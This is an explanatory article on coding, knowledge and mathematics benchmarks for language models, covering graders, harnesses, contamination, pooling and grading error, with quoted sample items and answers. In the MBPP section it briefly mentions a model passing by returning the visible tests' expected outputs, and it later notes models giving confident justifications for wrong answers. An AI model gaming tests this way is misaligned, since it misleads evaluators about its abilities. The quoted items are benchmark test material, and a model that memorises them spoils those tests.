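# Coding, Knowledge and Mathematics Benchmarks for Language Models, and What Their Pass Rates Show

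## What a benchmark score is made of

A benchmark for language models is a set of questions and a rule for deciding which answers are right. An evaluator runs a model through the set and publishes the share of questions it answers correctly. Developers quote these shares when they release a model, buyers compare them before choosing one, and researchers use them to judge whether a new training method works. MBPP and LiveCodeBench consist of programming problems, MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions from dozens of subjects, and MATH of competition mathematics problems.

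An item is one question or one programming problem. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, calls it a "test item", while other writers say "sample" or "example". The grader decides whether an answer is right. For code it is usually a test suite, a set of inputs with the outputs that a correct program should produce; for knowledge and mathematics it is an answer key. The harness is the software that sends the prompt to the model, extracts the answer from the reply and runs the grader. The pass rate is the share of graded answers that the grader counts as right. Usually no person reads the individual answers before the score comes out, which makes it practical to use thousands of items but also lets a fault in the grader or the harness go unnoticed.

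### What the model does with a prompt

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete.

The software usually picks each token partly by chance. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, the software picks the first about seven times in ten. The temperature setting controls the amount of chance, and at zero the software always picks the most probable token. A different token near the start of a program can change the rest of it, so two attempts at the same problem may produce different programs, one right and one wrong.

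Answers can vary between runs even at temperature zero, which should make them identical. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering article from an AI company, traces this variation to rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the model's additions. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model picks. An evaluator can therefore get different answers to the same question at busy and quiet hours without changing anything.

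### Training data and the training cutoff

The probabilities come from the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. Pretraining adjusts them using a huge body of text, and post-training then turns the result into a usable assistant. Anthropic (2026), the developer of Claude Opus 5.5, lists the model's training data sources as publicly available online information, public and private datasets, user data, and synthetic data generated by other models. Many benchmarks are also online, so their items can end up in the training data, which is called contamination.

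The training cutoff is the date after which the developer added nothing to the training data. A model cannot have trained on a benchmark item written after that date. Developers publish cutoffs, but *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of dated financial facts, notes that these dates vary in scope and definition. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* gives two dates for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a training data cutoff of July 2025 and a "reliable knowledge cutoff" of January 2025, up to which the model's knowledge is most extensive. An evaluator who used the January date would treat six months of possibly leaked items as new. For a later model, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives June 2026 for both cutoffs and September 1 as the release date.

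A stated cutoff may also cover only pretraining, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out, and data on users' preferences that the developer collected later can contain a little newer information. The release date is a safer limit, provided that the developer doesn't change the parameters after release and the model gets no newer information through its system prompt or tools. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses the release date when a developer publishes no cutoff. Using the release date leaves fewer usable items, because only those published after it remain.

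### Two items from prompt to grade

An item in a coding benchmark might read, "Write a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list." The harness puts this into a prompt with one example (for the list 3, 1, 2 the answer is 2). The model replies with a friendly sentence and a short program that sorts the list and returns the second-to-last element. The harness discards the sentence and runs the program on a hidden test suite.

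| Input list | Expected output | Program's output |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10, −4 | −4 | −4 |
| 5, 5, 4 | 4 | 5 |

The program counts the number 5 twice and fails the last test. Its grade is 0 rather than two thirds, because under the usual rule a program must pass every test. Jain and colleagues apply this rule to LiveCodeBench, whose problems have about 17 tests each. If the invented suite had not included the list with a repeated number, the same program would have received a 1. If the harness had left the friendly sentence in, even a perfect program would have crashed and received a 0. The grade therefore depends on the program, the tests and the extraction together.

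Suppose a multiple-choice question asks which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere, with the options (A) oxygen, (B) nitrogen, (C) carbon dioxide and (D) argon. The answer key lists B, and the model gives B a probability of 0.7. A harness that samples one reply will record a 1 about seven times out of ten and a 0 otherwise. At temperature zero, it will record a 1 almost every time. A harness can also skip the reply and use the probability of the correct letter as the score, which here is 0.7. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends this when the answer fits in one token and the model does no written reasoning first, because it removes the randomness of sampling.

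The scoring method can raise or lower a model's score. If a model gives a probability of 0.45 to A and 0.40 to B, the correct answer, the temperature-zero harness records a 0 every time, while the probability method gives 0.4. Guessing also helps more on multiple-choice benchmarks, because a model that picks letters at random gets a quarter of four-option items right, whereas random text almost never passes a test suite. A score of 40% on a multiple-choice benchmark is therefore not equivalent to 40% on a coding benchmark.

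Miller writes the score on item number $i$ as

$$s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$$

where $x_i$ is the average that the model would settle on over many attempts at that item and $\epsilon_i$ is the luck of the attempt in hand. For the nitrogen question $x_i$ is 0.7, so a right answer carries +0.3 of luck and a wrong one −0.7. The evaluator sees only $s_i$. The pass rate is the plain average of these scores over all items: with ten items, one attempt at each and eight right answers, it is 80%. For single attempts the usual label is pass@1.

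### Three claims behind "the model scored 80%"

A reader who hears that a model scored 80% on a programming benchmark may conclude that it passed 80% of the benchmark's items, that it would pass about 80% of similar items, or that it is good at programming. Each conclusion needs more evidence than the one before it, but people move from one to the next without noticing.

The narrowest claim a score can support is about performance on one fixed set of items. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, calls this benchmark accuracy. Measuring it requires a working grader, more than one run because chance affects each attempt, and a record of what the evaluator ran. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to keep full logs along with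 the model version, provider, prompts and settings, partly because two providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. The claim doesn't depend on how the items were chosen. It holds even when the benchmark is contaminated, since a model that has memorised the answers does pass.

Contamination invalidates the claim that a score carries over to similar items. Keller and colleagues use the term "generalized accuracy" for performance on all potential items like those in the benchmark, and Miller likewise treats the items as a random draw from an infinite, unseen supply. Real benchmarks are seldom built by random sampling. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 17.1% used random sampling at all, while another 12.3% relied entirely on whatever datasets were at hand. The paper gives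 the example of questions reused from AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The exam writers pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so success on these questions would not predict success with larger numbers.

An evaluator who wants to make this claim therefore has to define "similar" (other short Python functions, for example, but not whole applications), show how the items were chosen from that larger set, use enough of them, and check that the model did not see them in training. The margin of error also grows, though the score may be the same 80%. NIST's *New Report*, which announces Keller and colleagues' work, gives wider intervals for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy because the wider intervals also account for the selection of items.

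Support for the claim that a model is "good at programming" depends on construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence of the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Adding more items of the same kind cannot establish that claim. Bean and colleagues describe a chain of four links: a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, a metric that scores the task, and a claim about the phenomenon. Their example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. They judge GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics but want more clarity where the interpretation extends to logical reasoning.

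Many benchmark authors do not defend this chain. Only 53.4% of the articles in Bean and colleagues' review presented evidence that their benchmark measures what it should, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that researchers mostly report results as if they were the same as capabilities. In programming, for example, Jain and colleagues point out that engineers also repair faulty code, work out what existing code does and write documentation. A benchmark of short functions tests none of these skills. A convincing case for the broad claim would include results on those activities and on real work. It would also show that failures come from weak programming rather than something incidental, such as the answer format. In the review, 21.1% of the benchmarks require answers in a structured format such as JSON, and a model that knows the answer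 can still fail on the format.

### Pooling

Pooling means making one number by averaging results. A published score has often gone through several rounds of it, and each round discards something.

| Level | What goes into the average | What the average hides |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Several answers to one item | An item score of 0.6 does not show whether the wrong attempts shared one mistake or made different ones. |
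| Items | The scores on all items | The same 80% can mean failing a fifth of the items every time or failing every item a fifth of the time. |
| Topics | Pass rates in, say, algebra and geometry | Strength in one topic can cover for weakness in another. |
| Benchmarks | Pass rates on different benchmarks | A gain on one can cancel a loss on another that tests something else. |
| Models | Pass rates of several models | A figure for a group of models does not show which of them succeeded. |

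The difference in the row for items matters a good deal in practice. Someone who can check answers and try again will do well with a model that fails every item a fifth of the time, but trying again is useless if the model always fails the same fifth of the items.

Evaluators who combine repeated attempts at an item into one score must also choose a rule for combining them. If a model gets an item right in two attempts out of five, the mean is 0.4, a majority vote over right and wrong gives 0, and a rule that accepts one success gives 1. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that this choice changes what the evaluation measures, and asks evaluators to document it. The weights used to combine item scores into a pass rate matter just as much. If a model passes 90% of 90 algebra items and 20% of 10 geometry items, its pass rate is 83% when every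 item counts equally and 55% when each topic does.

FinCutBench reports all this in a few lines. Li and colleagues ask the model each question three times, average the three grades, and weight all questions equally. A month's accuracy is calculated over 200 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, with 50 on each of four kinds of financial information. A model strong on interest rates and weak on share prices could therefore have the same monthly accuracy as one with the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

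### The order of work

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announces draft guidance for evaluators, divides the work into three stages: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Within these stages, an evaluator first chooses a benchmark that suits the question and is hard enough to separate the models. The evaluator then checks the grader, because a faulty one makes every later number unreliable. Next, the evaluator samples the model, computes the pass rate and checks whether the items were in the training data. Error bars on the score and on the difference between two models are worth computing only after these steps, and ranking a larger field comes after that. Pooling over topics, benchmarks and models comes late because it hides details that the earlier checks depend on. The claim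 about ability comes last and may need evidence from outside the benchmark, since NIST notes that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective.

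## Choosing a benchmark

Six well-known benchmarks illustrate most of what an evaluator has to consider: HumanEval, MBPP, BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench for code, MMLU for knowledge and MATH for mathematics. The obvious consideration is whether the items resemble the work on which the models are being compared. Difficulty also matters, because a benchmark can only separate models that fail different numbers of items. A model that scores 96% on 500 items fails 20 of them, so no other model can score more than 4 percentage points higher. The evaluator also has to know which version of a benchmark a score comes from, since most of these names cover several sets of items.

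### Short Python functions: HumanEval and MBPP

Later coding benchmarks follow the pattern of HumanEval. Chen, Tworek and colleagues released it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) to test Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code. They wrote its 164 problems by hand because Codex had been trained on a large part of GitHub, which contains solutions to published problems. Each problem gives the model the first line of a Python function and a docstring, a short description of what the function should do, usually with examples. The model writes the rest of the function, and the harness runs it on an average of 7.7 tests per problem.

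Until then, most researchers had scored generated code by how closely its text matched a reference solution. Chen and colleagues found that the similarity scores of working and broken programs overlapped considerably, which is a good reason to run the code instead.

Codex had a pass@1 of 28.8% over the whole HumanEval benchmark, but its pass rate varied widely between items. It passed 90% of its attempts at an item that asks for 1 to be added to every number in a list. It passed about 17% on an item that asks for the sum of all odd numbers in even positions of a list, counting from zero, so the list 5, 8, 7, 1 gives 12. On an item about undoing a scheme that rotates letters in groups of three, it succeeded once in 200 attempts.

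Four years later, HumanEval scores had little room left to rise. The survey *Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Huynh and Lin, 2025) reports a score of 92.4% for OpenAI's o1. The testing company Vals AI, on its LiveCodeBench leaderboard (2026), calls HumanEval saturated, meaning that the best models now score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to be useful in comparing them.

MBPP, short for Mostly Basic Programming Problems, appeared a month after HumanEval. For *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) collected 974 items by asking crowdworkers with basic knowledge of Python to write a problem, a solution and three tests each. Half of the reference solutions have five lines or fewer. In a random sample of 100 items, 58% were mathematical and 43% involved processing lists (an item could count as both). In a typical item, the task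 is to write a function that checks whether a number is one less than twice its reverse, as 73 is (2 × 37 − 1 = 73).

The usual MBPP prompt includes the three tests that the grader will run. A model could in principle pass by returning the three expected outputs without solving the problem. Austin and colleagues checked for this with extra tests that the model had not seen, and found that its solutions generally passed those too. The visible tests also make legitimate solutions easier to write, because they clarify vague problem descriptions.

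Some of the descriptions are vague. One asks for a function "to count the number of squares in a rectangle" without saying what kind of squares. Austin and colleagues therefore edited and pruned part of the collection by hand, leaving 426 problems with clear wording and matching tests. On 100 problems that appear in both versions, the edits raised their model's score from 63% to 79%.

A published "MBPP score" can thus refer to different things. The original paper used 500 of the 974 items for testing, 374 for fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task), 90 for validation and 10 as worked examples in the prompt. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) uses 427 items, to match an earlier study. EvalPlus, a project that adds tests to both HumanEval and MBPP, has produced versions called HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Fine-tuning on the 374 items also raised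 the scores of most models in the original paper by about 10 points. This fine-tuning is legitimate, but it gives a model an advantage over one that was not trained on those items.

Pass rates also depend on how many attempts a model gets at each item. In 2021, the largest model Austin and colleagues tested solved 59.6% of MBPP, but they counted an item as solved if any of 80 attempts passed. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per item, and 70.2% when Chen and colleagues gave it 100. Comparing 59.6% with 28.8% would make MBPP look twice as easy, but most of the gap could come from the number of attempts.

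Both benchmarks test whether a model can turn a short description into a few lines of self-contained Python. They are still suitable for comparing small models, or successive versions of one model during training, where a quick check that takes little compute is enough. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026), for example, uses HumanEval to compare a 16-billion-parameter model with open models of its class. Several models wrote otherwise correct programs containing characters that Python rejects, so the evaluators removed those characters before running the tests. The resulting scores can be compared with each other, but they may be higher than scores from a harness without that step.

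HumanEval is also limited by its small size. Each of its 164 problems is worth about 0.6 percentage points, so models that score 91% and 93% differ by about three problems.

### Programs that call libraries: BigCodeBench

Most working programs rely on libraries, which are ready-made functions for jobs such as reading files, handling tables or drawing charts. HumanEval and MBPP barely test the use of libraries. BigCodeBench, released in 2024, has 1,140 items that require varied library calls and have more complex instructions than either. An invented example in its style would require a function that reads a table of sales, fits a trend line and returns a labelled chart. A model that chooses the right algorithm can still fail by getting the name of a setting wrong.

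Each item comes with two prompts. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui, 2025), which uses the benchmark, describes the Complete prompt as a detailed docstring with parameter types, usage examples and notes. The Instruct prompt condenses this into a shorter request, closer to what a user would type. The two measure somewhat different things because the Instruct prompt leaves more for the model to infer, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which prompt was used.

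The grader runs an average of 5.6 tests per item. Together, the tests cover about 99% of the branches in the reference solution, where a branch is one of the paths a program can take at an "if". A different program may have branches that the tests miss.

Ben Sghaier and colleagues used only the 148 items in the Hard subset because models already score close to the maximum on the easier ones. They tested five models, most with 8 to 14 billion parameters, using the Instruct prompt. The pass@1 scores ranged from 15.5% to 24.4%, a gap of about 13 items.

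Adding the tests to the prompt then raised scores to between 37.2% and 54.7%, even though some of the prompts told the models not to use them. This applies directly to MBPP, whose standard prompt includes the tests. A coding benchmark that shows models its tests partly measures how well they work from examples of the required output, and its scores will look better than those from a benchmark that hides its tests.

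BigCodeBench tests whether a model can write a single function that combines existing libraries, given a fairly detailed request. The Hard subset suits comparisons among small and medium-sized models that people might use for data handling or scripting. The full set is less useful for comparing strong models, because most of its items are easy, which pushes all the scores towards the top. None of the items requires a model to navigate a large existing program, which is a big part of professional work.

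### Contest problems with dates: LiveCodeBench

Jain and colleagues collected LiveCodeBench's problems from three programming contest sites, LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces. Each problem has a public release date, so an evaluator can score a model only on problems released after its training cutoff. Thousands of contestants had already attempted each problem, so someone would probably have noticed an unclear statement or a wrong test.

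"Short Sort", an easy problem in LiveCodeBench, comes from an August 2023 Codeforces contest. Three cards marked a, b and c are in a row, and the program must determine whether at most one swap of two cards can produce the order abc. The answer is yes for "acb" and no for "bca", which needs two swaps.

LiveCodeBench excludes problems with images. It also excludes problems that accept more than one correct answer, because its grader compares a program's output with a single expected output. In CodeContests, an older collection without this filter, about a quarter of the problems accept several answers, so its grader can reject correct programs. Because of the filter, LiveCodeBench contains few tasks such as "construct any schedule that meets these conditions".

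LiveCodeBench also leaves out very hard problems. Most models in 2024 scored close to zero on them, so they did little to distinguish one model from another. Its AtCoder problems all come from beginner rounds and are rated 500 or below. Codeforces problems proved harder still, and only 9 of the 511 problems collected by May 2024 came from there, compared with 267 from AtCoder and 235 from LeetCode. Anyone who uses a LiveCodeBench score to judge skill at Codeforces contests is therefore relying on very few problems.

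The contest sites' own ratings divide the 511 problems into 182 easy, 206 medium and 123 hard ones. "Hard" is relative to a range of difficulty chosen for the models of 2024. That range has an upper limit, so as models improved, fewer and fewer problems remained that they could not solve.

LiveCodeBench has four tasks, which Jain and colleagues illustrate with a single problem. The problem is to write a function that finds the most common values in a list of numbers and returns their combined number of occurrences. In the list 1, 3, 3, 4, 4, both 3 and 4 occur twice, so the answer is 2 + 2 = 4.

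- In code generation, the model writes the function from the description.
- In self-repair, it also receives its own failed program and the error, and has to correct it. In the example, the first attempt returns 2 because it counts the most frequent values and forgets to multiply by how often they occur.
- In code execution, it receives a finished program and an input, and has to work out the result without running it.
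- In test output prediction, it receives the description and an input but no program, and has to state the correct output.

Code generation and self-repair use all 511 problems. The 479 code execution items come from only 85 problems, and the 442 test output prediction items come from 181. Because many items in these two tasks share a problem, they provide less independent information than the same number of items from separate problems would.

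The four tasks rank models in much the same order. Jain and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between code generation and self-repair scores, where 1 would mean that one score predicts the other perfectly. But the gap between two models can change a lot from one task to another. On medium problems, a chance to repair its code raised GPT-4-Turbo's score from 24.5% to 36.9%, but Gemini-Pro's only from 8.5% to 9.4%. Evaluators who want to know how a model will do as an assistant that sees error messages therefore have a reason to run self-repair too. Most published scores cover only code generation, and according to systems-analysis.ru, an online reference site, the public leaderboard was accepting results only for that task in July 2026.

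The collection has grown in cumulative releases, whose sizes come from NVIDIA's documentation for evaluators.

| Release | Problems published from May 2023 to | Items | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | March 2024 | 400 | |
| v2 | May 2024 | 511 | 111 |
| v3 | July 2024 | 612 | 101 |
| v4 | September 2024 | 713 | 101 |
| v5 | January 2025 | 880 | 167 |
| v6 | April 2025 | 1,055 | 175 |

Version 6 was still the latest public release on 10 July 2026, according to systems-analysis.ru, so the name "Live" is now misleading. The training data of any model with a cutoff after April 2025 could include every problem in version 6, so problem dates can no longer rule out contamination in a comparison that includes such a model. An evaluator comparing two models with cutoffs at the end of 2024 still has well over a hundred newer problems to use.

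At first, LiveCodeBench separated models that HumanEval could not. Jain and colleagues found in 2024 that an open DeepSeek model with 33 billion parameters was only 4.3 points behind GPT-4-Turbo on HumanEval+, but 16.2 points behind on LiveCodeBench code generation. By September 2026, the top models' scores were close on LiveCodeBench too. On Vals AI's LiveCodeBench leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.1 was first with 90.52%, and the first twenty models were all within 4 points. GPT-5 Mini, the smaller and cheaper version of GPT-5, scored 86.61%, slightly above GPT-5's 85.91%. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark as saturated and does not run new models on it.

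A model's score also depends on who ran the test. There's An AI For That, a directory of AI products, lists developers' own LiveCodeBench results, including 93.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 89.6% for Kimi K2.6, both from April 2026. Vals AI measured 86.77% for Kimi K2.6, nearly 3 points lower. That gap is larger than many of the gaps between neighbouring models on either list. Different date ranges, prompts or time limits could each contribute to it.

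LiveCodeBench tests how well models solve short, self-contained algorithmic puzzles with exactly one correct output. It is still useful for comparing open and smaller models, whose scores vary widely. The lowest score on the Vals AI list is 9.92%. For strong models, the hard problems are the most useful, because Vals AI found that models scored near-perfectly on the easy problems but clearly struggled with the hard ones.

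### Exam questions: MMLU

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) measures breadth of knowledge. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, had students collect questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice material for the US medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and each has four options. The test set has at least 100 questions per subject. The paper reports 14,079 in total, though a later study, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), gives 14,042.

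One high school mathematics item reads, "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?" The options are 75, 76, 22 and 23. The answer is 76, but someone who subtracts 25 from 100 and forgets to count both ends would choose 75.

The original harness shows the model up to five solved examples from the same subject, then the question. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A, B, C and D it gives the highest probability, so grading is fast and needs no judgement about wording.

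Random guessing earns 25% here, and a simple calculation shows how much that inflates a result. Suppose a language model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and picks at random among $m$ options on the rest. Its expected score is

$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{m}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{s - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}.$$

GPT-3, the best-known model when MMLU came out, scored 43.9%. With $m = 4$ this gives $k = 0.25$, so it could answer about a quarter of the questions without guessing. The formula is only a rough guide, because a model that can rule out two wrong options does better than random guessing even when it can't identify the right one. It still shows why the difference between 25% and 45% matters more than it first appears, and why scores below about 30% are almost uninformative.

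GPT-3's overall result also doesn't show how much its accuracy varied by subject, from 69% in US foreign policy to 26% in college chemistry. Among people, crowdworkers without special training got 34.5%, while Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at 89.8%. That estimate is rough at best, because it combines the results of very strong candidates on the original exams with educated guesses for exams without published results.

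CodeSOTA, a site that tracks benchmark records, puts the highest MMLU score at 92.4%, up 2.4 points from Gemini Ultra's 90.0% in December 2023. Errors in the answer key make the last few points hard to interpret, since a model gets credit on a wrongly keyed question only by giving a wrong answer.

MMLU-Pro is the usual successor to MMLU. LLM Stats' leaderboard page *MMLU-Pro* describes over 12,000 questions in 14 subject areas, with ten options each, and reports that scores drop by 16% to 33% compared with MMLU. Fewer lucky guesses can explain only a little of this drop. A model that knows 80% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 85% on average with four options and 82% with ten, a loss of 3 points. The rest of the drop must come from harder questions and from wrong options that are harder to rule out. Scores have since risen, and LLM Stats lists Qwen3.7 Max first with 89.6%.

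MMLU tests whether a model can recognise the right answer to exam questions in a wide range of subjects. It doesn't show whether the model would have produced the answer without seeing the options, or would have answered "I don't know" when it didn't have the answer. It is useful for comparing small models and for checking whether a change to a model, such as compressing it to run on a phone, has damaged its general knowledge. The test is large enough to help detect small drops, since even 1 point corresponds to about 140 questions. MMLU-Pro serves the same purposes for somewhat stronger models.

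### Competition mathematics: MATH

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from US high school competitions such as the AMC and the AIME, with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. The problems cover seven subjects: prealgebra, algebra, intermediate algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, and precalculus. Each has a difficulty level from 1 to 5 relative to its subject, so a level 5 problem in prealgebra may be easier than a level 3 problem in precalculus.

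In one item, Tom has one red, one green, one blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the model must work out how many different pairs he can choose. One pair has two yellow marbles and six have two different colours, so the answer is 7. The item has no answer options, so a guess is unlikely to be right.

The model writes its final answer inside a marked box, and the grader compares it with the answer key. The grader has to accept different ways of writing the same answer, so Hendrycks and colleagues treat 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, ignore spaces, make units optional and allow the factors of a polynomial in any order. The working earns no credit. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026) shows a model simplifying a sum of trigonometric terms correctly until the last step, where it estimates the sum of 7.547, 1.420 and 0.031 as about 8 instead of about 9. It therefore answers 11 instead of 12 and scores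 0, the same as a blank reply.

As a rough test of human performance, six university students attempted 20 of the problems in an hour without a calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 and missed the other two because of arithmetic slips.

The models of 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on MATH. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that, if the trend held, a model would need about $10^{35}$ parameters to reach 40%, which no one could build. They concluded that progress would require new methods. The best models now score close to 100%, which shows the risk of choosing a benchmark because a trend line predicts that it will stay hard.

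Most evaluators now run MATH-500, a subset of 500 problems from the MATH test set. Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* credits it to the OpenAI paper *Let's Verify Step by Step* and gives a top score of 99.4% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. Gemini 3 Pro leads Vals AI's January 2026 list with 96.40% (482 problems solved), ahead of Grok 4 with 96.20% (481) and GPT-5 with 96.00% (480).

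The two companies' scores for GPT-5 differ by 17 problems, many times the gap between the top models on either list. They may have used different reasoning settings, prompts or rules for extracting the answer. The problems may also differ, since Vals AI describes its 500 as its own sample from MATH. Scores from the two lists therefore do not belong in one ranking.

MATH tests whether a model can reach a short, checkable answer to a competition problem of a familiar type. It contains no proofs or open-ended questions. Vals AI archived it as saturated, but the scores it lists still range from 25.40% to 96.40%, with Llama 3.1 8B at 44.40%. A developer of small models can learn a lot from those differences, especially when results are also reported by subject and level. As with MBPP, it matters whether a model trained on the public training problems.

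### The six side by side

The top scores show how much room for improvement is left on each benchmark, but they cannot be used to rank the models because they come from different years and harnesses.

| Benchmark | Test items | Source | Answer format | Grader | Released | Best published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 164 | Written by hand at OpenAI | Body of a Python function | 7.7 tests on average | July 2021 | 92.4%, OpenAI o1 (Huynh and Lin, 2025) |
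| MBPP | 974 in all, 500 in the test split, 426 in the edited set | Crowdworkers | Short Python function | 3 tests, shown in the prompt | August 2021 | 59.6%, any of 80 attempts (Austin and colleagues, 2021) |
| BigCodeBench | 1,140, with 148 in Hard | Practical tasks that use libraries | Python function | 5.6 tests on average | 2024 | 24.4% on Hard, small models only (Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2025) |
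| LiveCodeBench | 1,055 in v6 | Programming contests | Python program or function | About 17 tests on average in v2 | 2024 | 90.52%, Claude Fable 5.1 (Vals AI, 1 September 2026); 93.5%, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reported by its developer (April 2026) |
| MMLU | About 14,000 | Exams and practice questions online | One of four letters | Answer key | September 2020 | 92.4% (CodeSOTA, undated) |
| MATH | 5,000, with 500 in MATH-500 | US high school competitions | Number or expression in a box | Answer key with rules for equal forms | March 2021 | 99.4% on MATH-500, GPT-5 (Artificial Analysis, undated) |

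The entries for MBPP and BigCodeBench are far from the state of the art in late 2026, since one is for a model from 2021 and the other is for a group of small models. A low figure in either entry is not evidence that the benchmark is still hard for the strongest systems.

### What current reports use instead

LiveCodeBench has lasted longest in developers' own reports. Developers have reported scores on it for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, and the tracking site There's An AI For That lists a result of 80.0% published with Google's open model Gemma 4 in April 2026. Another tracking site, LLM Reference, has an entry dated 26 October 2026 with the Qwen team at Alibaba's version 6 score for Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash. These models mostly have parameters that anyone can download or are smaller and faster, and their developers want to compare them with earlier models of the same kind. An old benchmark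 makes this easier because the earlier models already have scores. HumanEval and MBPP are now used mainly in research papers, often to test whether a method improves a given small model.

For contest programming, the harder successor is LiveCodeBench Pro, in which medallists from programming olympiads examined the models' work. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng et al., 2025) reports that models did well when the main difficulty was writing the program out carefully. They did worse on subtle algorithmic ideas and on problems with many separate cases, and often gave confident justifications for wrong answers. These findings are about the models of 2025 and should not be assumed to hold for those of late 2026. The method remains useful because developers can learn more from failures sorted by the kind of reasoning involved than from a single pass rate.

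Independent evaluators have moved further from the original format. Artificial Analysis now runs FrontierCode 2.0, which has 132 tasks in real open-source projects and measures whether a maintainer would merge the model's change. Its version of Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 complex tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Both are closer to professional work than writing a five-line function. Knowledge benchmarks include GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions on which PhD-level experts score 65% and skilled non-experts with web access score 34%. Another is HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-written test. In mathematics, many evaluators switched from MATH to the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

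Newer tests can also become outdated quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that leading models gained 30 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam in one year, and that tests meant to stay challenging for years become saturated in months. An evaluator who plans to track progress over several years should expect to change benchmarks, and to run some models on both the old and the new one to link the two sets of results.

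Harder benchmarks also tend to be smaller, because each item takes an expert longer to write and a model longer to attempt. One item is worth 0.8 points on FrontierCode 2.0, 1.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 3.3 on the AIME, compared with less than 0.01 on MMLU. Strong models' scores can differ more on these harder benchmarks than on MMLU or MATH, but a single lucky or unlucky answer shifts the score much more.

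A short trial of the candidate models on, say, 50 items can help with this choice. If they all pass 48 or more, the remaining items are unlikely to separate them clearly, and a harder benchmark or stratum is a better use of the budget. If they all pass only one or two, an easier benchmark will be more informative. If the scores fall in between, the next step is to read a sample of the failed answers, because the grader may have marked some correct answers wrong.

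## Checking that the grader is right

A test suite accepts a wrong program if none of its inputs triggers the bug. It rejects a correct program if an expected output is wrong, or if a test requires something that the problem description never mentioned. Answer keys for knowledge and mathematics questions also accept some wrong answers and reject some correct ones. These errors do not affect all models equally, because models make different mistakes and write correct answers in different ways.

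### How grading errors change a score

Let $p$ be the true rate, meaning the share of a model's answers that really are right. Let $r$ be the share of right answers that the grader rejects, and $a$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

$$\text{observed rate} = p(1-r) + (1-p)a.$$

The first term counts right answers that pass, and the second counts wrong answers that pass. If two models have the same $r$ and $a$, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by $1-r-a$, so their order stays the same as long as $r+a$ is below 1. With both error rates at 5%, a true gap of 4 points is measured as 3.6 points.

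The order can change when the error rates differ, as in this invented example.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate ($p$) | 70% | 66% |
| Right programs rejected ($r$) | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong programs accepted ($a$) | 5% | 20% |
| Right programs that pass, as a share of all | 66.5% | 62.7% |
| Wrong programs that pass, as a share of all | 1.5% | 6.8% |
| Observed rate | 68.0% | 69.5% |

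Model B is 4 points worse but scores 1.5 points higher. Its $a$ could be higher because its bugs are harder to catch. A program that crashes on every input fails any test suite, while one that mishandles only empty lists passes unless the suite includes an empty list.

### EvalPlus and HumanEval+

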